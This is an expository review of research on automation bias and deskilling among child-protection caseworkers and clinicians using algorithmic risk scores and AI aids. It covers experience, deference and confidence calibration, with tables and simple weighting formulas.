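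The working paper *Routinized Deference* (2025) argues that caseworkers under time pressure default to the algorithm. In national data from 2010 to 2023, it finds that agencies that adopted screening algorithms did not investigate more, but the share of their investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper infers deference from those totals, since the data do not show anyone reading a score. The share could also have fallen for other reasons. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, for instance, only the formal track requires a finding, so an agency that moves families to the informal track could confirm less maltreatment even if its workers treated the score the same way as before.

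The table sets out the main differences between the places where researchers have looked at decisions more directly.

| Place | Who decides | When they see the score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | Team | After a first view | Slightly more investigations of high-risk reports |
| Grimon and Mills's county | Team | After the allegation, before deliberating | Same investigation rate at each score, less harm |
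| Haim and Vaithianathan's county | Team | During the meeting, mornings only | Possibly fewer investigations of low-risk reports |
| Northampton County | Supervisor | With the case records | More placements and services at the highest risk |
| Allegheny County | Screener, then supervisor | Before the decision is final | More investigations of high-risk reports, fewer of others |

The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. If Grimon and Mills had only tested whether investigations rose with the score, as Eiermann and colleagues did, they would have found no effect and might have concluded that workers ignored the tool. But they also used hospital records, which indicated that workers had not ignored it. The score may therefore also have improved discussions in Douglas County in ways that a count of changed decisions would miss, although the transcripts give little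 sign of it.

Timing probably also matters. A team that has already agreed to close a report has a position to defend when the score appears. This is one reason a late score may protect against over-reliance but may also achieve little. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, the score came before the deliberation and could influence what people discussed. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the decisions of teams there that saw the scores matched high scores no more often than those of teams that didn't.

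Working in teams may also weaken the score's influence. In both Colorado trials, a caseworker impressed by a high score had to persuade her colleagues, which is why Haim and Vaithianathan think group discussion makes automation bias less of a concern. But both changes of mind in Douglas County began with one uneasy caseworker, and someone deciding alone might have dismissed her own unease. Grimon and Mills found signs that larger teams benefited more from the tool, but they could not rule out chance, and the county had not assigned people to teams at random.

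The effect of training is harder to judge. The workers in Grimon and Mills's study had helped design the tool, and the county had trained them with examples of when not to follow it, such as a child with a long history but a trivial new allegation. At the end of the trial, supervisors there could still correctly explain that the score only summarised history. Caseworkers in Douglas County had a less clear understanding of what went into the score. Better understanding might make people use a score more wisely without making them follow it more, which would fit the results in both counties.

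The studies differ most clearly in the rules attached to the score. The teams in Colorado could freely disregard it, while a screener in Allegheny needed a supervisor's approval to close a report with the "mandatory" label. After Allegheny introduced the tool, the gap in investigation rates between reports that qualified for the label and all other reports grew from 4 percentage points to 28, a far bigger shift than in any of the team-based studies. This is a before-and-after comparison in a county that also differs in other ways, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the rule. But a score that workers were free to ignore would probably have had less effect.

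The colour of a risk score may act as a weak rule for caseworkers. Haim and Vaithianathan's tool displayed risk in bands from green to red, and they compared reports just on either side of each boundary. Reports just inside the red band were more likely to be investigated than those just below it in orange, particularly through a formal investigation. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, and crossing from "very low" to "low" went with fewer investigations. Nobody would deliberately investigate less because the risk was higher, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

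### When workers ignore the score

A worker who ignores the tool can't be over-relying on it. But agencies buy these tools partly to correct workers' mistakes, and a score can't do that if it never changes a decision. The county in Grimon and Mills's trial spent about $280,000 on its tool over two years.

The usual measures of review can hide this. Take the formula from the previous section, where e is the share of cases the tool gets wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of right answers that they spoil. Suppose a worker never looks at the tool's advice and is right in a share h of cases, and that her mistakes have nothing to do with the tool's. When the tool is wrong, she is right with probability h, so d = h. When the tool is right, she is wrong with probability 1 − h, so f = 1 − h. Then

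accuracy = (1 − e)·h + e·h = h

which is what she would have achieved with no tool at all. If she is right 80% of the time and the tool 90%, she "corrects" 80% of its errors, and an agency that checked only those cases would think her an excellent reviewer. Yet she also spoils 20% of its right answers, and the final decisions are 10 percentage points less accurate than the tool.

The pattern in Douglas County is slightly different. Teams welcomed scores that agreed with them and discounted those that did not. Using scores this way can make people more confident without making them more accurate. If a team closes a report that it would have closed anyway, the file still contains a low score, and a later reader may mistake it for a second opinion that the team weighed.

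Caseworkers may have been right to reject some of these scores. Grimon and Mills's results for top-scoring children suggest that some teams know when to set a high score aside. To reject a score carefully, a team has to consider whether the score reflects something the team has missed. In the Douglas transcripts, teams put much more effort into explaining why the score was wrong than into finding out whether it was right. Without the children's later outcomes, nobody knows how often the teams' explanations were correct.

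Haim and Vaithianathan describe the agency's problem as an "adherence paradox": a tool that workers are free to ignore tends to have no effect, so it needs a rule behind it to have one. They suggest that agencies investigate every case with a high or very high score by default, unless the team overrides the default and gives its reasons. This would at least force the team to engage with the score. But writing reasons takes time, and a tired team can avoid the work by agreeing with the score, as some of Allegheny's screeners may have done with mistaken labels.

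## Do less experienced caseworkers follow the tool more?

Less experienced caseworkers probably do follow the tool more, but in the main field study from child protection the difference was small. Medical experiments with deliberately wrong advice have found much larger differences. Neither kind of study shows whether newcomers follow a tool because they know less or because they have never had to decide without it. Time on the job should give them the knowledge they lack, but it may not give them any practice at deciding without the tool.

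### New and senior screeners in Allegheny

Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 28,736 reports that Allegheny's hotline handled between December 2016 and December 2019, leaving out those on which screeners had no discretion. They sorted the 76 screeners by how many reports each had handled before and after the county introduced its tool in August 2016. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the chance of an investigation rose with each extra point of risk score.

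| Group | Who is in it | Screeners | Reports | Rise per score point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | At least 300 reports before the tool and 300 after | 11 | 11,680 | 0.78 |
| Junior | Started after the tool arrived, at least 300 reports | 16 | 9,803 | 1.09 |
| Temporary | Everyone else | 49 | 7,253 | 0.71 |

If two otherwise similar reports had scores five points apart, a senior screener would be about 4 percentage points more likely to investigate the higher-scoring one, and a junior screener would be about 5.5 points more likely. These estimates come from a regression that compares reports with similar allegations and families and accounts for the month and the supervisor.

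The difference between juniors and seniors is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. Juniors' decisions might respond to the score anywhere from 5% to 75% more strongly than seniors'. A second type of regression, designed for yes-or-no outcomes, gave a clearer result in the same direction. Still, the comparison depends on 27 screeners, and a few unusual ones could shift it.

Seniors and juniors differed more in how often they investigated overall. In the regression, the gap was widest for low-scoring reports. Juniors were almost 10 percentage points less likely than seniors to investigate a report with a score of 1, and about 4 points less likely with a score of 20. Juniors may have trusted low scores too much, or seniors may have investigated many reports that didn't need it, which would also make seniors' decisions look less sensitive to the score.

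Senior screeners may also have had harder cases. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex reports to experienced screeners. The average scores were nearly the same in all three groups, but a score doesn't capture everything that makes a report complex.

"Senior" here refers to screeners who had screened reports before there was a score, when they had to look up a family's records and decide for themselves what the records meant. A screener who started in September 2016 still counted as junior at the end of the study, despite having more than three years of experience by then.

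The results for temporary staff don't fit a simple pattern of less experienced workers following the tool more. Temporary staff had handled about 150 reports each during the study, far fewer than the juniors, yet their decisions tracked the score no more closely than the seniors' did, and significantly less closely than the juniors' (p = 0.016). Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that people who rarely see a tool may not come to rely on it, but could not test this. The group is also defined broadly enough that it could include both a veteran who left soon after the tool arrived and someone who covered a few weekends.

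Juniors' decisions may follow the score more closely partly because of when they worked. The faulty database queries described earlier distorted the scores until February 2019, and a new version of the tool had arrived a few months before that. In separate regressions on reports about Black and White children, Cheng and Chouldechova found that each extra score point was associated with a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the investigation rate after the repair, compared with 0.6 in the earlier period. Juniors joined after the tool arrived, some perhaps years after, so they may have done more of their work in the later period. The main regression doesn't allow the score's influence to change over time. By a rough calculation, the whole difference between juniors and seniors would disappear if the share of their reports that juniors handled after the repair were about 23 percentage points higher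 than the seniors' share, which would be a large gap but not an absurd one for new hires.

Experience made no detectable difference to how screeners dealt with the faulty scores. Among reports that screeners were free to close, investigation rates were higher when the score was too low, by 14 percentage points for seniors, 15 for juniors and 14 for temporary staff. These families probably gave other grounds for concern, but juniors seem to have responded to them as much as seniors did, so they can't have been relying on the score alone.

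There is weak evidence that seniority helped when a screener wanted to close a report with the "mandatory" label. When the score behind the label was too high, supervisors approved investigations of seniors' reports about 5 percentage points less often than when the score was correct. There was no such drop for juniors, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Cheng and Chouldechova think seniors may be better at making the case to a supervisor.

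Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of whether a child had come to harm, so they studied only how closely decisions followed the score. Their study therefore can't show whether junior or senior caseworkers made better decisions, or that the juniors over-relied on the tool. If the score ranks families better than the seniors do, the juniors' habit of following it more closely is an improvement.

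### What checklists did to newcomers in Queensland

Records of decisions also can't show how newcomers learn to make them. Gillingham and Humphreys looked at this more directly in *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2009), an ethnographic study in Queensland, Australia, where the Department of Child Safety had adopted checklists from the Structured Decision Making family. They studied how practitioners used four of these tools during intake and investigation. They found that practitioners did not use the tools as the designers had intended, and that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise.

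Gillingham (2009) focused on one checklist, the Family Risk Evaluation Tool. Practitioners saw it as "just another form to fill in" and did not use it to help them decide. It also failed to direct services to the children who most needed them.

Some practitioners ignored the tools, but in *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), Gillingham reported that they were most useful to new practitioners, who lacked the experience to know what to do. He also warned that the tools might impair their professional development. In the subtitle, he asks whether agencies are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". A newcomer may treat the form's questions as the whole assessment, whereas a veteran who has already decided can fill in the form afterwards and lose only some time.

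This account of how a tool could keep people inexperienced is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. An ethnographer can see that newcomers rely on a checklist, but showing that it held them back would require a comparison with similar newcomers who learned without it, and who might have done worse. The practitioners in the 2009 study thought that developing expertise through higher education would be a better strategy than the tools, but people with professional training have some stake in that conclusion.

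The Queensland findings may not carry over to risk scores, either. To complete a checklist, a worker has to find out who lives in the home and what happened before, so she at least practises collecting the facts. A score calculated from government databases needs no input from her. The score could be worse for her learning, because she can skip the records, or better, because she has more time to think about the family.

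Experience may also help caseworkers recover when a tool fails. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha's two-year ethnography of an American agency, describes caseworkers who had to collect information about families and feed it to several algorithms. When the algorithms worked badly, the caseworkers did what Saxena and Guha call "repair work" to fix the resulting problems with decisions and paperwork, with little time and few resources. Presumably this takes someone who knows how the process should have gone. American child welfare agencies have high staff turnover, so they may have few such people.

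The same ethnography includes a case in which a tool supported professional judgement. It was a simple algorithm built around the caseworkers' own decisions, within an approach that takes account of past trauma, and it led to better outcomes for families. The agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. So the damage Gillingham describes doesn't seem inevitable, though avoiding it may cost more than the software.

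### Wrong advice to doctors with different levels of experience

Medical researchers can give novices and experts the same wrong advice on cases with known answers, which is hard to do at a hotline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in an artery. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with commercial software that marked suspected aneurysms. In half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless.

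Three of the radiologists were trainees with at most a year in the specialty. When they read the scans alone, they rated the harmless spots "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. When they saw the software's false alarms, they did so in only 7. The three radiologists with moderate experience gave that rating 18 times alone and 14 times with the software, and the three most experienced gave it 19 times in both cases. The trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for these spots 9 times without the software and 21 times with it.

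When they worked alone, the trainees did as well on these spots as the experts. They knew enough to dismiss the spots, but they gave up their correct answers when the software gave different ones. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because a lack of knowledge about the spots can't explain it.

But the trainees had good reason to follow the software. On their own they found only 69% of the real aneurysms, while the experts found 94%. With the software, the trainees found all of them. A trainee who knows she misses almost a third of aneurysms, but can't tell which of her answers are wrong, is sensible to take every alarm seriously. False alarms also increased, though the measured increase could be due to chance. Whether the extra detections were worth more false alarms depends on how much worse a missed aneurysm is than an unnecessary scan.

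The experiment had only three people at each level. Kim and colleagues had shown everyone five correct examples beforehand to build trust in the software, and had told them to look at its marks before the original images. Both probably encouraged them to defer to it. The researchers had selected the scans based on what the software marked, so the results provide little evidence about aneurysms that the software misses, where errors of omission would occur.

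An experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues found a similar but less comforting pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that accuracy fell from 79.7% when the advice was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. When the advice was wrong, the middle group did hardly better than the novices, and even the most experienced were wrong more often than right. These figures compare good advice with bad advice rather than aided with unaided readings, so the radiologists might have made some of these errors without any advice.

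In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points both for students and for participants overall. Wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points for students and 4.8 points overall, so the feedback affected students more than the whole group only when it was wrong.

The differences in these experiments are far larger than the one in Allegheny. One reason may be that the researchers compared people whose experience differed more. The most experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study had worked for 8 to 18 years, while a screener in Allegheny could count as senior after a few hundred reports. Another reason may be that they separated wrong advice from right advice. The Allegheny figures mix the two, so a screener who follows only good scores would look the same as one who follows some good and some bad.

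Experience may also protect caseworkers less than it protects radiologists. A radiologist's judgement can improve because later tests often reveal whether she was right. Allegheny's screeners got no such feedback, so ten years at the hotline might make someone more settled in her views without making her better at noticing when a score is wrong.

### Losing a skill by not using it

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave her to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills she used to practise every day, which fade once the machine does the work. She may need more skill than before, since the machine tends to fail in unusual situations. Bainbridge also noted that the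 automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

People now call this deskilling, which means either losing a skill or never learning it because a tool does the work that would have taught it. Allegheny's juniors, who had never screened a report without the tool, closely resemble Bainbridge's second group.

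Her argument applies only partly to screeners, because they still take calls and question callers rather than watch a machine run, so they keep practising those parts of the job. The score could replace the work of going through a long family history and judging how much danger it points to. But screeners may not have been good at this in the first place, and practice without feedback may not have taught them much, in which case they have less skill to lose.

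The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced software in late 2021 for spotting bowel growths. After that, whether doctors used the software depended on the date of the examination. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the researchers looked only at examinations without the software, 795 from the three months before it arrived and 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

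Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers had assumed that experienced clinicians would be less affected, according to The Hospitalist. They also reported that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled people are susceptible, but the same pattern would be expected if those centres had had a lucky few months beforehand.

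Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, and that it is unclear how all the patients came to be examined without the software.

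Zhou is also concerned that the earlier and later patients differed in ways the researchers may not have fully adjusted for. The difference in sex, at least, can't explain the result. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have gone up.

In their journal letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They mean that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. They consider this harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed for when the tool is absent or wrong. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not fall, which fits this view. But doctors found only about 50 of these before exposure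 to AI and 40 after, too few to rule out a moderate decline. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

A larger trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Seven were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last rates were about the same. The six experienced doctors' rate hardly changed throughout.

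Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the tool is gone. This would fit Osmani's idea of a changed habit, such as waiting for the software to mark something instead of searching. But a child protection agency that has bought a tool doesn't plan to take it away, so the loss could last as long as caseworkers use it.

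The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a moderate loss. Its margin of error includes a fall of about 5 percentage points in either group, close to the 6-point fall in Poland, although the two studies counted different growths. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. These doctors had also gained more than a year of practice between the first phase and the last. If they would normally have improved in that time, the lack of change might mean that the software slowed their learning. The trial can't show whether it did, because it had no group that never used the software.

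More importantly for Allegheny's juniors, everyone in both studies already knew how to perform colonoscopies, and most or all of them had presumably learned without the software. So the studies test whether people lose a skill they already have. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who start with such software may never learn to search well by themselves. Budzyń and colleagues agree that this needs testing and that there is little evidence so far.

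### Telling the two explanations apart

Newcomers may follow a tool because they know less. They recognise fewer warning signs and have seen fewer families, so the score adds more to what they have. Any practice should reduce this kind of dependence, including practice with the tool. The alternative is that they never learned to decide unaided. In that case, ten more years with a score on the screen won't help, because on every report the score has done the part they needed to practise. (A worker may also know enough and defer because she doubts herself, which is a separate cause.)

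To separate these, a researcher would count two kinds of experience for each worker. Let U be the number of reports she has decided without a tool, T the number she has decided with one, and w the weight she gives to a wrong score. A simple model is

w = w₀ − b·U − c·T

where w₀ is the weight that a complete beginner gives it. If lack of knowledge is the cause, b and c should both be positive and about equal. If what matters is learning to decide unaided, b should be positive and c close to zero. It is even possible that c is negative, meaning that people lean on the tool more as they get used to it. Cheng and Chouldechova propose splitting experience in this way as a next step. Their own groups can't do it, because the juniors had no unaided experience and usually less experience overall.

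The two explanations predict different things in situations that agencies could look for.

| Situation | If newcomers know less | If they never learned to decide unaided |
|---|---|---|
| A worker has used the tool for years and has never worked without it | She resists wrong scores about as well as a senior | She still follows them like a newcomer |
| A recruit has long experience in a county without a tool | She resists wrong scores | She resists wrong scores |
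| The system goes down and nobody has a score | Long-serving workers decide well, however they trained | Those who trained with the tool decide worse |

The recruit is useful because she helps separate unaided experience from date of hiring. In Allegheny, everyone who had worked at the hotline unaided had started before August 2016. These people may differ from later recruits in age or training, and they also chose to stay in a job that many leave. A county that compared only its own staff could mistake any of these differences for an effect of the tool.

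Comparing junior and senior caseworkers on the Allegheny reports that get no score would give some indication of how each group decides without the tool. But these reports involve families with almost no records, who are unusual and for whom weighing a long history matters least, so the comparison could miss differences in that skill.

An experiment would be more convincing. An agency could randomly choose half of its new screeners to work without the score for their first six months. Both groups would then decide the same old cases, first without a score and then with one that the researchers had sometimes made wrong. This would show whether six months of unaided work makes screeners less likely to abandon a right answer. Hospital records like those in Grimon and Mills's trial could supply the outcomes. Withholding scores temporarily is plausible, since the county that Haim and Vaithianathan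 studied did it every afternoon for technical reasons.

The aneurysm experiment came closest to this design, since it recorded what the trainees thought with and without the software. It suggests that how much people know doesn't always predict how much they rely on the software, at least for three trainees looking at harmless spots. No comparable test exists for caseworkers, and a comparison group is getting harder to find in Allegheny because the county introduced its tool more than ten years ago and turnover is high, so most of today's screeners have probably never worked without it.

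## Why does low confidence lead a worker to follow the tool?

A caseworker may know enough to reject a wrong score and still follow it because she doubts her own judgement. This is a problem only if the doubt is unjustified. Someone who is often wrong should give more weight to outside advice, and a tool that is usually right can be a good source of it.

### When a worker should defer

Suppose a caseworker and a tool each estimate the danger to a child on a scale from 0 to 20. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, so the worker's error on a case gives no clue to the tool's. Call the worker's typical error σh and the tool's σt (both are standard deviations). If she averages the two estimates, giving the tool a weight of w and herself a weight of 1 − w, the average squared error of the result is

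w²·σt² + (1 − w)²·σh²

This is smallest when

w = σh² / (σh² + σt²)

If the tool's typical error is 2, a novice whose error is 4 should give the tool a weight of 0.8, which is 4² / (4² + 2²). A veteran whose error is 2 should give it 0.5, but she will give it 0.8 if she wrongly believes her error is 4.

The weight a worker gives the tool can change her decision. Suppose the agency investigates when the combined estimate is above 10, the worker's own estimate is 14, and the tool's is 8. If she gives the tool a weight of 0.8, the combined estimate is 9.2 and she closes the report, but with a weight of 0.5 it is 11 and she investigates. If the child is in danger, the novice who closes the report has made a mistake, though she made the best use of the information she had. The veteran who closes it has over-relied on the tool, because proper use of her own judgement would have led to a visit.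 Her confidence was miscalibrated, meaning that it did not match her accuracy, but the case file would not show how her mistake differed from the novice's.

The table shows how accurate each worker ends up, and adds a novice who overrates herself.

| Worker | Actual error | Error she believes she has | Weight on the tool | Error after combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.79 |
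| Overconfident novice | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| Veteran | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Underconfident veteran | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.65 |

With these numbers, too much confidence does more harm than too little. The underconfident veteran still does better than the tool alone, but the overconfident novice would have done better by copying it.

In child protection, the two errors often won't be independent. A screener looks up much of the same county data that goes into the score, so a missing record can mislead both. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes

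w = (σh² − ρ·σh·σt) / (σh² + σt² − 2ρ·σh·σt)

With a correlation of 0.5, the novice should give the tool a weight of 1, because her own estimate no longer adds anything. The veteran's best weight is still 0.5, but combining the estimates only reduces her error from 2 to 1.73. Agreement between her and the tool is also weaker evidence than it seems.

Professionals may not account for the overlap between a tool's information and their own. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists did no better on average when they had AI predictions. The researchers attribute this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own information. Radiologists did perform better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked.

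A worker has reason to give the tool less weight when she knows facts missing from its data. Suppose a screener learns that the father with the arrest record moved out last month. The tool's estimate for this family is probably further off than usual. If its typical error in such cases is 4, the veteran should lower its weight from 0.5 to 0.2. The best weight therefore changes from one report to the next, but a worker who doubts herself in general may defer even when she has the better information. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people relied too much on algorithms when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when those insights were less valuable. People would show this pattern if they gave an algorithm roughly the same weight in every case.

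### Self-doubt and trust in the tool

A worker may follow a tool because she distrusts herself or because she trusts the tool. *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared these two reasons using chess puzzles. Its data record, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), describes 100 people who each attempted 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move, got feedback on it, and then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. During the experiment, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% for some participants and rose from 20% to 80% for the others.

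Chong and colleagues found that whether people accepted the AI's suggestions depended on their confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI. Skill may explain part of this, since weak players have good reason to doubt themselves and to accept suggestions.

In another experiment, trust in the AI mattered about as much as self-confidence in whether people asked for advice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. For each event, participants could ask for advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand, and they did so 81% of the time. Their odds of asking were about a fifth as high when they were one standard deviation more confident in their own planning, and about five times as high when they were one standard deviation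 more confident in the AI.

The studies measured different things, though. Chong and colleagues studied how people used suggestions that were shown to them automatically, while these participants chose whether to see any advice. Once they had it, their self-confidence made little difference to how much they copied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between plan and advice fell by only 0.03 for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence, and over half of the plans were more than 80% similar to the advice.

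The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice. Of the plans by people who asked for advice, 15% included that step, compared with 30% of the plans by people who declined it. Those who declined might have been better planners, so in a second experiment, with 300 people, the researchers decided at random who would receive advice, and removed three steps from it. People with advice included 18% of the removed steps and people without it included 25%, so the advice did cause people to overlook things.

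Less confident people in the second experiment also overlooked more, but by about the same amount with and without advice, so there is no sign that low confidence made the incomplete advice more harmful. People who doubted themselves also had good reason to use the advice, since with it their plans included 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% without it.

Feeling unsure is also a poor guide to when to follow the tool. In the experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and decided again. They felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice. But when they switched to a correct AI answer, they felt no more confident than when they made mistakes. They rated their confidence after the second decision, so their doubt may have resulted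 from switching rather than caused it.

### How a tool can change a worker's confidence

In the chess experiment, people often blamed themselves when the AI was at fault. Its bad suggestions led to more wrong final moves, and the negative feedback lowered people's self-confidence. This made them more likely to accept its suggestions, so they could come to rely on an AI that was performing badly. Similarly, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) found that people became more likely to accept an AI's suggestions blindly when their own approach to a task unexpectedly failed.

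It is hard to say whether this happens at a hotline, because the chess players in the experiment got feedback on every puzzle, while screeners rarely learn what happened to a family. A screener who learns that a child was harmed after she closed the report could lose confidence in herself or, if the child had a low score, equally in the tool.

A tool that displays how certain it is can affect a worker's confidence more directly. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to use facts such as age and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then another 40 alone. The system was right 80% of the time, and the confidence it displayed also averaged 80%.

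In the second round, participants' confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, rising for some and falling for others. Part of the change persisted in the third round, when they no longer had the AI. The change was smaller among participants who found out after each prediction whether it was right.

People did not become more accurate, though. They were correct about 64% of the time on their own. Most were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made their calibration worse. In the first round, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but confidence and accuracy were not significantly related in the later rounds.

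This did not make people more deferential. Among the 90 participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often and made less accurate final decisions. These correlations are modest, between about 0.2 and 0.35, but they suggest that a confident tool can reduce over-reliance and still make decisions worse. Perhaps a tool that displayed low confidence would make people doubt themselves and defer more. Li and colleagues did not test this, since everyone used the same system.

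The study also had no comparison group that went through the second round without AI, so we can't be certain that the displayed confidence caused the change. The timing supports that explanation, since the gap narrowed when the AI appeared. It's less clear how the finding applies to Allegheny's scores. They rank children by risk and don't show how certain the tool is, although a screener might read a score of 19 as near-certainty.

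In Colombatto and colleagues' second experiment, people who started out unsure ended up somewhat more confident with advice than without it, while those who started out sure ended up somewhat less confident. Advice made no difference for someone with average initial confidence (p = 0.999). These effects did not carry over to the next event that participants planned alone. The researchers conclude that receiving advice increases people's confidence in themselves, which is a broader claim than their figures support.

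### People who overrate themselves

If people weigh advice against how accurate they think they are, those who overrate themselves should rely too little on a good tool. *Knowing About Knowing* tested this on 249 people who answered logic questions with advice that was right two thirds of the time. After six questions, they guessed how many of their final answers were correct. The table groups participants by whether their guess was too high, exact or too low.

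| | Guessed too high | Guessed exactly | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 32% | 53% | 50% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 27% | 41% | 67% |
| Final accuracy | 45% | 61% | 72% |

People who overrated themselves did use the advice less, but those who underrated themselves were the best at resisting wrong advice. This seems to contradict the idea that low confidence leads to over-reliance.

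But the way the researchers sorted people could have produced much of this pattern. They compared each person's guess at their score with their actual score, which they achieved with the AI's help. If everyone had guessed four out of six, those who scored three would count as overrating themselves and those who scored five as underrating themselves. Rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, so it can put them in the "overconfident" group even if they weren't especially confident. Asking people to rate their ability before they saw any advice would have been a cleaner test.

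*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attempts to recalibrate people's confidence. The same caution applies to these attempts, because someone first has to establish which people are overconfident.

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, found no over-reliance even when people had little confidence in their answers. They had 132 people sort 256 distorted images into 16 categories, such as bears and bicycles. For three quarters of the images, an AI's suggestions were on the screen from the start. Each participant used an AI that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. All three groups did better with the AI's help than without it.

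The researchers offer three explanations. Almost everyone is an expert at recognising everyday objects, so participants had a good sense of their own ability. They had to state their confidence, which may have made them think harder. They also saw the right answer after every image, so they could learn when to trust the AI. A screener who has to predict whether a court will remove a child has no lifelong practice at the task and doesn't see the right answer after each decision.

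Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also used a lenient test for automation bias. They compared people's accuracy with the accuracy they would have had by always accepting the AI's answer, so someone could accept a lot of wrong advice and still show no bias by this measure.

Their data show that the AI also did badly on the images that made people unsure, which is a problem for anyone who defers whenever a case seems hard. In the formula, σh and σt both rise on hard cases, so the best weight on the tool may not change. For example, a family that has just moved to a county may have few local records, so both the screener and the tool have little information. The screener's doubt is a reason to find out more, but it doesn't make the tool's score more accurate.

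### What caseworkers said in interviews

There is very little evidence about how confident caseworkers are in their own judgement, or whether this affects how they use a tool. Cheng and Chouldechova counted the reports that screeners had handled, which doesn't measure how confident they felt.

Interviews by Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, come somewhat closer. She interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites, one in the United States and three in Britain. The American site used a risk score. One British site used a dashboard that flagged children who met set criteria, and the other two used an AI tool that produced a two-page brief. Snow also asked all the practitioners how they would handle three invented cases.

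Only one practitioner deferred to the tool. Nine combined it with their own judgement and five ignored it. Two people fell into more than one group.

The person who deferred was a manager who had more than ten years of experience and used the dashboard. Early in the interview, she said that even five flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child whom the tool rated as high risk, although the practitioner's contact with the child had given no cause for concern. The manager replied that five flags were very significant and that she would investigate immediately.

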